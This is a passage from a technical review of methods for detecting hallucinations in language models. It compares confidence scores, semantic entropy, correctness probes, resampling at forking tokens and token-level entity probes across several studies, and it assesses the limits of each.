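A calculation shows why confidence scores fail here. If there are 100 possible cities, the best guess about an unfamiliar person's birthplace is right with probability $\rho + (1-\rho)/100$. This is 0.01 when ρ is 0, 0.505 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.901 when ρ is 0.9. A model that has learned a person's birthplace should give it a probability close to 1, so the difference in probability between recalling and guessing shrinks from 0.99 to about 0.10 as ρ rises from 0 to 0.9.

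The probes' failure is more surprising, since the argument from identical distributions doesn't apply to them. One possible reason is that when surnames predict most birthplaces, a model gains less from storing each person's birthplace separately. So there may be less difference between recalling and guessing for a probe to detect. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The experiment also defines hallucination unusually. The new people have no birthplaces, so an answer about one of them is unsupported but not strictly false. If the researchers had assigned them birthplaces by the rule used for the others, guessing from the surname would be right about 90% of the time when ρ is 0.9. The experiment therefore tests whether a detector can tell recall from an educated guess, not whether it can find wrong answers. That distinction still matters to a user who wants to know where a particular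 person was born, rather than where people with that surname usually come from.

Training the models to say "I don't know" didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues added such refusals to the fine-tuning data and tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people with similar names. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. This happened at every model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

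Nearly all the accuracy lost after refusal training came from refusals, and almost none from wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the training suppresses the recall of knowledge, but their breakdown suggests a simpler explanation. The models had apparently become worse at distinguishing people they knew about from people they didn't, so they refused some questions they could have answered and answered some they should have refused.

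The wording of a question can have the same effect as a surname. Another version of the experiment tied one question template to a particular attribute during fine-tuning. Perplexity's AUROC was close to 1 without this link but collapsed as the link grew stronger.

### Real questions and GPT-5

Nobody can set ρ for a model trained on real text, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly a question is associated with an answer. They asked four models each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, ten times and took the most common answer. If $A_q$ is the set of articles that mention the things named in the question, and $A_a$ is the same for the answer, the association is

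$$J = \frac{|A_q \cap A_a|}{|A_q \cup A_a|}.$$

For example, if 1,000 articles mention the question's subject, 600 mention the answer and 150 mention both, $J$ is 150/1,450, or about 0.10.

In one example, a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has an association of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. The model may have based its answer on her profession, much as the smaller models guessed from surnames.

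The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by strength of association. They applied the same detectors to GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have open weights. Detection got steadily worse as the association grew stronger, and most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest association.

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, which they used through an interface, they measured only the models' stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 and the agreement among the ten answers. Both rose with the strength of the association. This is weaker evidence than a fall in AUROC, because the averages seem to include right answers as well as wrong ones. True facts also tend to appear in the same articles, so some of the extra confidence may be justified. The GPT-5 results are consistent with associations causing confident errors, but they don't show that the model's confidence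 fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Why a model that generalizes makes confident guesses

Wang and colleagues also prove a result about kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of training points, giving the most weight to similar ones. Every label is +1 or −1. In one region, the "correlation region", a point's location predicts its label 99% of the time. In another, the "noisy region", each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so a model can only memorize it.

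The ideal prediction is the average label at a location, which is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 (or −0.98) in the correlation region and 0 in the noisy region. The size of the prediction serves as the model's confidence. The researchers treat predictions about new points as hallucinations, so a detector should flag those and accept predictions about training points. The table shows the level that confidence approaches in three kinds of model, given enough data.

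| Model | Training points in the noisy region | New points in the correlation region | New points in the noisy region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth fit that ignores noise | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Pure memorization | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorizes the training data and also generalizes | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

Detection is easy only for the model that purely memorizes, but that model has learned nothing it can apply to new points. The model in the last row is the closest to a language model, which stores many individual facts and also learns general patterns. Its guesses about new points in the correlation region pass any threshold below 0.98.

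Those guesses are right 99% of the time, so the theorem mostly describes unsupported answers that happen to be correct. The model gives the 1% that are wrong the same confidence as the correct ones. The theorem covers only confidence scores, so it doesn't explain why probes fail. It extends to transformers only when they are so wide that their training behaves like kernel regression, which may not be true of real models.

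### Calibrated models and unavoidable errors

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibrated models must produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. The rate is close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to other errors and added that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know".

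These results concern how often models produce falsehoods, not whether a detector can find them. Many of the errors they predict should be fairly easy to detect. For example, a calibrated model that has learned nothing about someone's birthday spreads its guesses over 365 dates, so ten sampled answers would nearly all differ.

Misleading patterns make the errors harder to find. With ρ at 0.9, a calibrated model would give its guess about someone's birthplace a probability of about 0.9 and be wrong about 10% of the time. Calibration limits how common confident errors are, but it doesn't reveal which confident answers are wrong. Xie and colleagues argue that reward training pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, which can remove even that limit.

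Calibration also does little to stop a model from repeating popular falsehoods. Pretraining fits a model to its training text, so if 95% of the text on a subject repeats a misconception, a well-fitted model will usually repeat it too.

### Wrong despite knowing the answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it has learned correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain of its answer. To test for knowledge, they generated six answers to each question, one with greedy decoding and five at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a model as knowing the answer if all six were right, and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between.

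The researchers classed 65% to 67% of TriviaQA questions as known for Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, compared with 31% to 35% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some included an instruction to be truthful, some were worded like ordinary requests for help, and others were written in the voice of a hesitant or weak student.

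The models now got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. Even a prompt that asked for truthful and accurate responses caused errors. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, but said "Arctic fox" under this one.

To check that the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state to push it towards correct answers. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, but only 5% to 7% of those they made without knowing it. This supports the distinction, although most errors of both kinds remained.

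They measured certainty in three ways: by the first token's probability, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. They set a threshold for each measure to separate right answers from errors as well as possible, using equal numbers of both. For errors the model made despite knowing the right answer, the table shows the percentage that counted as certain.

| Measure of certainty | Questions | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Gemma 2 9B Instruct |
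|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6 | 22.4 | 24.8 |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Lead over second token | TriviaQA | 18.1 | 21.8 | 22.9 |
| Lead over second token | Natural Questions | 42.1 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2 | 22.8 | 20.7 |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0 | 31.2 | 24.0 |

Across all the models and measures, the figures range from 9% to 43% of a fairly small group of errors. Mistral 7B got about 9% of the known Natural Questions wrong under realistic prompts and was certain in 20% to 42% of those errors, or roughly 2% to 4% of the questions it knew. The figures exclude the much larger number of questions that the models never answered correctly, so they don't show what share of all errors are confident. A developer would need that share to estimate the limit on AUROC.

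Sampling-based semantic entropy gave lower rates of confident errors than the two first-token measures for Mistral 7B, but not for its instruction-tuned version. The problem doesn't seem to disappear with size either, since Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its wrong answers as Gemma 2 9B.

On Natural Questions, the average overlap between the certain errors under two different prompts was 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random samples of errors of the same size, so the certain errors weren't just noise around the threshold. Still, most certain errors under one prompt were not certain errors under another. Asking a question in several ways might therefore expose many mistakes that sampling repeatedly from one prompt would miss, although it would take more than one pass.

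Simhi and colleagues also tested how well different methods detect these errors. Uncertainty-based methods did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on the certain errors. This gap was partly inevitable because they had selected those errors for high certainty. A linear probe on the last token's hidden state did almost as well on the certain errors as on the rest. Increasing the share of certain errors in the probe's training data improved their detection by a few points.

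This is useful evidence that a correctness probe can overcome the limit on entropy, because the models generated these answers themselves. But the researchers used prompts to induce the errors, so a probe might do less well on errors that arise in normal use.

### Common misconceptions

The misconceptions in TruthfulQA are a severe test for measures of uncertainty. Cho and colleagues measured these AUROCs on it:

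| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

In a separate analysis, they report an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Average semantic entropy was slightly higher for incorrect answers (0.115) than for correct ones (0.060), but the samples mostly agreed in both cases, as expected from the argument from identical distributions.

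The comparison may be somewhat unfair to semantic entropy. Cho and colleagues drew only five samples, at a temperature of 0.7 and without the least likely tokens, which makes disagreement less likely. Their probes compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A score that depends only on the question can't separate such a pair, and they don't make clear whether the entropy test used these pairs.

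That explanation doesn't apply to P(True), since its prompt contains the answer. For Qwen2 7B it reached 0.93 to 0.95 on three standard question sets but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA in a second test, where a classifier based on the hidden states reached 0.93. The table above gives 0.64 for the same model, so P(True) seems to depend heavily on the setup. In principle, P(True) can catch an error by having the model judge the answer, but the model usually judged the misconceptions to be true when asked directly.

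The probes didn't rely on obvious features of the answers' wording. Answer length alone had an AUROC of only 0.54, and the probe still reached 0.93 on paraphrased answers.

The signal that the probes detect in text a model reads also seems to affect what the model writes. When Cho and colleagues shifted Qwen2 7B's hidden states along the probe's direction during generation, its error rate on new TruthfulQA questions fell from 0.61 at one extreme to 0.52 at the other. Random directions had almost no effect. Cho and colleagues judged these answers by word overlap, which is a crude method.

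### Why do probes succeed on misconceptions and fail on invented people?

This question is unsettled. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the probe on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) reached 0.80 on TruthfulQA, while the probes on the much larger SmolLM2 failed when ρ was high.

The most plausible explanation is that the two tasks differ in what the model has learned. Web training text probably includes corrections of common misconceptions as well as the misconceptions themselves, so a model's hidden states may represent a claim as disputed or false even if the model usually repeats it. For an invented person, the model has only the surname to base a guess on, and no stored fact that the guess could contradict. In *HACK*, the models had learned the right answers and the probes did well, which fits this explanation.

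The tests also differ in the text the probes read and in what they had to detect. Cho and colleagues gave the models finished answers, half of them wrong, so their probes could compare true and false text on the same subject. Wang and colleagues' probes read answers that the models had generated, and had to detect whether a person was familiar to the model. Changing only the middle name makes that especially hard, because the new name keeps the first name and surname of someone in the training data.

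The invented profiles are a good way to separate these explanations. Even when ρ is 0.9, about a tenth of the people in the training data don't fit the pattern for their surname. Suppose a model has stored such a person's correct birthplace but gives the surname's usual one under a different prompt. A probe that works by detecting conflicting knowledge should catch this error. If the probe still fails, the difference probably lies in the supplied answers or the type of task.

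The probes' success on misconceptions is encouraging for developers, but in the transfer tests, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on other question sets. A developer would need training examples that include confident errors, which are the hardest errors to find without an answer key.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

In longer responses, a model can also be confident in an error because it has already made a related one. For example, if a biography gives the wrong birth year, the age it gives later will probably be wrong too, even if the model is confident in the calculation.

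Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied such chains in long responses from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using a language model with web search to check each claim. In responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was. The risk was 1.08 times as high as after a supported claim for the smallest model and 1.71 times as high for the largest (50% versus 29%). Larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall, but these were more likely to come in runs. Part of this clustering could be because some topics within a response are harder than others.

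Chakrabarti then measured semantic entropy for the first unsupported claim in a run and for the unsupported claims that directly followed.

| Model | Semantic entropy, first error | Semantic entropy, later errors | Number of first errors | Number of later errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
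| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Errors later in a run had 28% to 34% lower entropy than those at the start, and there were almost four times as many of them. A detector with a single entropy threshold would therefore be more likely to catch the start of a run than the rest of it.

Chakrabarti explains this with a version of the argument from identical distributions. The study's risk measure is based on how much a model's token probabilities disagree with those of a stronger model, which a detector that reads only the first model's probabilities can't calculate. The detector could still pick up some of the risk if the first model's uncertainty is correlated with the disagreement, but the strength of that correlation has to be measured.

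The way the study calculates entropy may also explain part of the drop. For each prompt, Chakrabarti drew 25 complete responses and classified each one as supporting a claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The entropy measures how evenly the responses are split among the three groups. Each response starts again from the prompt, so most won't contain the original error or anything that follows from it. If 24 of the 25 responses never mention the claim and one contradicts it, the entropy is only 0.17, although the responses give no evidence that the model is confident in the claim.

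Sampling new continuations from just before the claim would directly test whether the earlier error has made the model confident. The comparison also includes only unsupported claims, so it can't show how many of the later errors a detector would miss. That would require the entropies of the supported claims in the same responses.

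## Long outputs: resampling and token-level studies

Most of the evidence so far comes from answers of a few words. Longer outputs raise two further problems. The model's answer may be settled hundreds of tokens before the end, so confidence measured at the end would miss the model's earlier uncertainty. A long reply may also contain dozens of claims, and a single score can't show which ones are false.

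### What a reading at the end misses

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first problem with a question about the current British head of state. If the model writes "The current year is 2021", it will almost certainly go on to name Queen Elizabeth, but if it writes 2024, it will name King Charles.

Suppose the model writes 2021 with a probability of 0.6 and 2024 with 0.4, and then names the matching monarch 99% of the time. Before it writes the year, the probability that it will end up with Queen Elizabeth is

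$$0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 \approx 0.60.$$

Once it has written 2021, the probability is 0.99. In general, the probability of a final answer $a$ to a question $q$ is an average over all the chains of reasoning $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r).$$

Confidence read at the final answer token is only $P(a \mid q, r)$, the probability of the answer given the question and the one reasoning chain the model wrote. It does not capture uncertainty about which chain to follow. This may partly explain why Müller and colleagues found P(True) scores close to 1 on long worked answers.

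First-token confidence doesn't solve this. When a response starts with reasoning, its first token isn't part of the answer, and by the time the answer appears, the reasoning has already determined it.

A probe might do better than a token probability here, because the hidden state at the end could still contain information about a doubtful step. Bigelow and colleagues had no access to hidden states and did not test this.

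### Resampling from every token

To find out where a response becomes committed to its answer, Bigelow and colleagues went back to every token of it and let the model continue again from there. They used GPT-3.5 in three steps:

1. Generate one response with greedy decoding, and record the most probable alternatives at each token.
2. At each position, take every candidate token with a probability of at least 5% (up to ten of them), and sample 30 continuations from each.
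3. Use a second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to extract the final answer from every continuation.

If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after choosing token $w$ at position $t$, the distribution at that position is

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. A statistical model then looks for sudden changes in $o_t$ along the response. Bigelow and colleagues call a token that causes such a change a forking token.

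The clearest case is a HotpotQA question that depends on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer when the model continued from any of the first 33 tokens. At token 34, the greedy response named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. The estimated confidence was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

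In a physics question from MMLU, the fork came at the first digit of the result. The model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, and the correct answer was 8.9. Measuring confidence would have revealed this uncertainty at that digit but not at the answer letter a few words later. The right place to measure isn't always obvious, though. In a GSM8K problem, both forks were at opening brackets before details the solution didn't need.

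The study covered about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

| Task | Responses with a sudden change | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 32% | 0.26 |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

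The simple average over the tasks is 29%, and with so few questions, each task's rate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. The rates measure changes in the likely answer rather than errors, so they can include responses that fork from a wrong answer to the right one.

The last column measures something different: the chance of getting through the whole response without sampling a token that would greatly change the likely answer. "Greatly" means a shift at least as large as one from 50:50 to about 92:8. If $h(t)$ is the probability of sampling such a token at position $t$, survival up to position $T$ is

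$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr).$$

Small risks add up over a response. With a 1% risk at each of 150 tokens, survival is 0.22. (The formula printed in the paper is $1-\prod h(t)$, which would give a value close to 1 here. The reported values fall along each response, so the mistake is probably only in the text.)

The coin-flip task shows why both measures are useful. None of its greedy responses contained a sudden change, but average survival was only 0.20, so sampling would often have led away from a greedy path that looked stable.

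### How much of the instability was noise?

The 2024 paper concluded that GPT-3.5's path to an answer is much more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest. Part of that impression came from using too few samples. If half of all possible continuations end in a certain answer, the share among 30 samples has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so two neighbouring positions with the same true distribution will typically differ by about 13 points. With 1,000 samples, they will typically differ by about 2 points.

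Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 MMLU questions and sampled 200 continuations for each likely next token, at every token for Llama and at every sentence for DeepSeek. For two questions, they sampled 1,000 per likely token instead of 200. The whole dataset took 1.77 billion tokens.

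With hundreds of samples, the curves became smooth almost everywhere. The likely answer stayed the same or drifted slowly, except for sharp changes at a few forks. The remaining differences between repeated estimates shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected from pure sampling noise. So much of the apparent chaos was sampling noise, and most tokens make little difference to the answer.

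The appendix to *Forking Fast* seems to report 35 questions in which at least 15% of the probability moved to other answers between neighbouring positions, and 21 in which at least 20% did. These figures suggest that forks occur in a substantial minority of responses, though they are not directly comparable with the 43% for GPT-3.5 on MMLU because the models and the definition of a fork are different.

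It's less clear whether noise also explains the low survival rates. With 30 equally weighted samples, two estimates of the same 50:50 distribution would differ enough to count as a great change only about once in a thousand comparisons. But the 2024 paper's formula also weights each continuation by its probability, even though likely continuations already appear more often in the samples. The probabilities of long texts differ by orders of magnitude, so a few continuations could dominate a batch of 30 and make the estimates much noisier. Nobody seems to have recalculated survival with more samples and equal weights.

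Resampling is a research tool and far too expensive for routine error detection. The original version used about a million tokens per response. *Forking Fast* reduces the cost by averaging neighbouring positions between forks, which at 30 samples and a reading every four tokens is worth about 3.3 times as many samples. Readings can't be too far apart, however. With 30 samples, the average error near forks rose from 0.07 with a reading every four tokens to 0.16 with one every 16, at which point the method had effectively missed the fork. (An error of 0.16 means that 16% of the probability is on the wrong answers.)

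A detector that uses less compute would have to detect a fork from the model's state without sampling. Bigelow and colleagues suggested in 2024 that hidden states might make this possible, but they didn't test it in either of their papers.

### Entropy at each step of a chain

Another approach measures uncertainty only at the boundaries between reasoning steps. In a method Zhao proposed earlier in 2026, the model completes the solution five times after each step, in at most 150 tokens. The entropy of the five answers is the measure of the model's uncertainty at that point.

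Suppose the answers split 3–1–1 after the first step, then 3–2, then 4–1, and finally all agree. The entropies are 0.95, 0.67, 0.50 and 0, which fall at every step. A chain with entropies of 0.50, 0.67 and 0 also ends at 0, but it fails the test because its entropy rose once. Zhao reported that chains with steadily falling entropy were right more often, and that the total size of the fall didn't matter.

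Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, reran the method on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the full GSM8K test set (1,319 problems) and MATH-500 (500 harder problems). Cochran preregistered the hypotheses, and the main one held up. For Qwen2.5-7B, chains with steadily falling entropy were more accurate by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 points on MATH-500. The claim about the total fall in entropy did not hold up in general. For Qwen, the total fall's correlation with correctness was −0.02 on GSM8K, close to Zhao's result, but 0.41 on MATH-500.

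Cochran also made a comparison that was not in the registered plan but is more relevant here. Cochran ranked the chains by last-step entropy alone and compared this with the yes-or-no test for falling entropy and the number of times the entropy rose. The table shows AUROCs.

| Model and problems | Steadily falling? | Number of rises | Final-step entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 |
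| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH-500 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 |

Final-step entropy beat the yes-or-no test in all eight cases and beat the number of rises in seven. There are two reasons this doesn't contradict the argument that a reading at the end comes too late.

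Final-step entropy depends on five sampled continuations, not a single point, so it is a small version of the agreement methods from earlier sections, applied near the end of a chain. It does not measure the probability of the final token.

Second, the method usually measures doubt before the model states its answer. If a chain already ends with an answer, the continuations are empty, so the method uses the previous step instead. This happened in 65 of the 67 finished chains among the 100 MATH-500 problems that Cochran examined in detail. The method therefore detects doubt that is present just before the answer, and this doubt may disappear once the model has written the answer down.

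The AUROCs are also somewhat too high because Cochran used the same five final samples to compute the entropy and to label the chain. A chain counted as correct if the majority of those samples were correct. With the chain's own answer as the label for the 100 problems, the AUROC of final-step entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698. The AUROC of the number of rises stayed at 0.660, so most of the gap between the two disappeared. The yes-or-no test is at a disadvantage either way because it can't rank the chains within each of its two groups.

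The figures for the DeepSeek model need particular caution because Cochran limited every chain to 600 tokens. In a sample of 50 MATH-500 problems, this left 58% of the model's chains unfinished. Its accuracy on GSM8K was only 34%, far below what it can achieve. A high final entropy may often have meant that the model had reached the token limit. For Qwen on MATH-500, a longer limit reduced the share of unfinished chains from 36% to 3%, and the link between the total fall in entropy and correctness did not weaken. Cochran did not repeat this check for DeepSeek.

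Readings from early in a chain were less useful. The first two changes in entropy recovered only 50% of Qwen's accuracy gap on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500. This fits Lugoloobi and colleagues' finding that predictions made before any reasoning get worse as models reason for longer.

### One score for many claims

A biography, a legal summary or a medical explanation has no single final answer to check. *HalluEntity* (2025) contains 157 biographies by GPT-3.5, divided into 18,785 short units such as "March 9, 1941" or "Ramos Mejia". The average biography has 120 units, and 15% of all units are hallucinated. Almost every biography will therefore contain some error, so it is more useful to detect which units are wrong than to score the whole text.

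The paper tests five scores based on token probabilities. None of the 17 models tested wrote the biographies, so the scores measure how surprising the text is to another model, as with most of HALT's results. With Llama 3 8B, the AUROCs were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Negative log-probability of the token | 0.57 |
| Entropy of the next-token distribution | 0.57 |
| CCP, which ignores alternatives with the same meaning | 0.57 |
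| SAR, which gives more weight to tokens that affect the sentence's meaning | 0.67 |
| Focus, which counts only keywords and passes doubt on from earlier tokens | 0.78 |

Using a larger model hardly helped. One reason for the weak results is that both errors and token-level confidence increase as a sentence goes on. In the first six words, 9% were hallucinated, compared with 25% of the words in the middle and 36% of the last six. Confidence is lowest at the start of a sentence, when many continuations are possible.

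Position alone might do better than token probability. If the three parts of a sentence were equally long, a rule that gave later parts a higher risk would have an AUROC of about 0.67, the same as SAR. This comparison is rough because the position rates count words while the AUROCs count units, but studies of this kind should report position as a baseline.

Focus's AUROC of 0.78 is partly due to words such as "he" and "on", which count as units but are almost never labelled as errors. Focus gives these words a score of zero, which raises its AUROC even if it cannot tell a true name from a false one. According to the paper, Focus often flags correct names. At its best threshold, 62% of the units it flagged were not errors.

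Scoring whole claims with a model's own probabilities works no better. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 200 questions from LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual replies. Neither token probability nor entropy reliably beat guessing on whether a claim was correct. A score for a whole claim mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording.

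### The first token of an error

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, looked more precisely at where an error begins, using the unsupported passages marked in RAGTruth. They computed token probabilities for responses by Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each model had between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

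They then compared hallucinated tokens with all other tokens, separately for each position within a passage. For the first token, entropy and perplexity had AUROCs close to 0.8 for all four models. For later tokens, the AUROCs were only slightly above 0.5. Seo and colleagues' "Harry Potter" example shows the same effect, since the rest of the phrase is easy to predict after the first wrong token. This also helps explain why averaging over a claim works so badly, because six of the tokens in a seven-token passage carry almost no signal.

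The AUROC of 0.8 probably overstates how well this would work as a detector. The first token of a name or number tends to be hard to predict even when it's correct, while the comparison group includes many easy tokens such as word endings and "the". Snel and Oh checked non-hallucinated text for a similar pattern, but they grouped its tokens by position in the response, not by position within a name or phrase. A fairer test would compare the first token of a false detail with the first token of a true one. The false alarms on correct names in *HalluEntity* suggest that the AUROC would be lower on that test.

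Results also varied greatly between responses. The start of a false passage isn't known in advance, so a detector has to score every token, and the signal is likely to be brief.

### Probes that flag invented names and dates

A probe can also score every token as the model writes it, instead of taking a single reading. The scores all come from the same pass and require no extra samples. In an early attempt, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes that reliably found unsupported passages on familiar data. The probes transferred poorly from one task to another, and from errors inserted by editors to errors that models make themselves.

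Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used much more varied training data in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They expanded LongFact's 2,280 prompts about tenfold, adding biographies, requests for citations and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 with web search then picked out names, dates, places, citations and similar details from the replies and checked each one. A detail counted as hallucinated if Claude labelled it "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information".

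The linear probe reads the hidden state of each token at a layer near the end of the model. Labelling every token in a false detail as wrong would be misleading, since in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last two digits are false. Training therefore shifts gradually from evaluating the probe's score on every token to evaluating only the highest score in each detail, so that the probe can learn which token reveals the error. In use, a detail's score is also the highest score among its tokens.

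A second version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. HealthBench contains medical questions that were not in the training data.

| Questions and model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, 8B | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact, 70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
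| HealthBench, 8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench, 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA, 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |

The probes clearly outperform the other methods on long replies, where single-token probabilities work worst. They do as well on unfamiliar medical questions as on LongFact. But on TriviaQA, where each reply has one answer to judge, token entropy beats the linear probe for the smaller model.

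Token entropy still performs well above chance on LongFact, with an AUROC of 0.742, but the study of whole claims found it useless on the same kind of prompt with a similar model. The results probably differ because Obeso and colleagues used the most uncertain token in a name or date, which avoids mixing in the model's uncertainty about wording.

Semantic entropy may be at an unfair disadvantage here because it was designed for short answers, and Obeso and colleagues had to adapt it to details within a long reply.

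### How reliable are the flags?

The labels contain many mistakes. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 details. In Wikipedia passages with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Systematic mistakes could make the probes look better than they are, because Claude labelled both the training and the test replies. For example, Claude may mislabel a true but obscure detail because web search finds no evidence for it. A probe that learned to flag obscure details would then be scored as correct.

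The TriviaQA results are some protection against this, since trivia questions have known answers.

An AUROC of 0.9 still leaves many errors. On long replies, the LoRA probes catch about 70% of hallucinated details at a threshold that also flags 10% of correct ones. In a reply with 100 details, 20 of them invented, such a probe would flag 14 of the invented details, miss the other 6, and wrongly flag 8 correct ones. That could help someone who is going to check the flagged details, but it isn't accurate enough to delete them automatically.

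Obeso and colleagues also tested using the probes to decide when to abstain on SimpleQA. The system stopped and returned an "I don't know" response as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold improved accuracy on the questions it answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers say the approach is not ready for practical use.

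A probe trained on trivia data such as TriviaQA is also likely to do worse on long text such as essays. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on short answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long replies than probes trained on long replies, and more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long replies lost less than 0.05 when tested on short answers.

Transfer between models was much better. A probe on one model usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of its normal performance when that model read text written by another. The probe therefore can't depend mainly on the writer's private uncertainty, which is consistent with the small self-knowledge effects found by Xiao and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues. Most of the signal seems to come from how plausible the detail is to a capable reader. Probes on larger models performed better, and text by larger models was harder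 to judge.

Some errors don't involve an invented detail. If a model credits one real scientist with another's discovery, the scientist and the discovery are both real, and only the link between them is false. Claude sometimes marked a longer phrase in such cases, so the probes catch some of these errors, but their training doesn't cover them systematically.

### Do the same probes work on reasoning?

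Obeso and colleagues also applied their probes to MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without training them on any mathematics. They gave each solution the highest score of any of its tokens.

| Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

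This result is surprisingly good for a detector trained on names, dates and trivia answers, and it suggests that the probes respond to something broader than invented names. The scoring rule may also help, because it takes the highest score anywhere in the solution and so can catch a sign of error in an early step that would no longer be detectable at the end.

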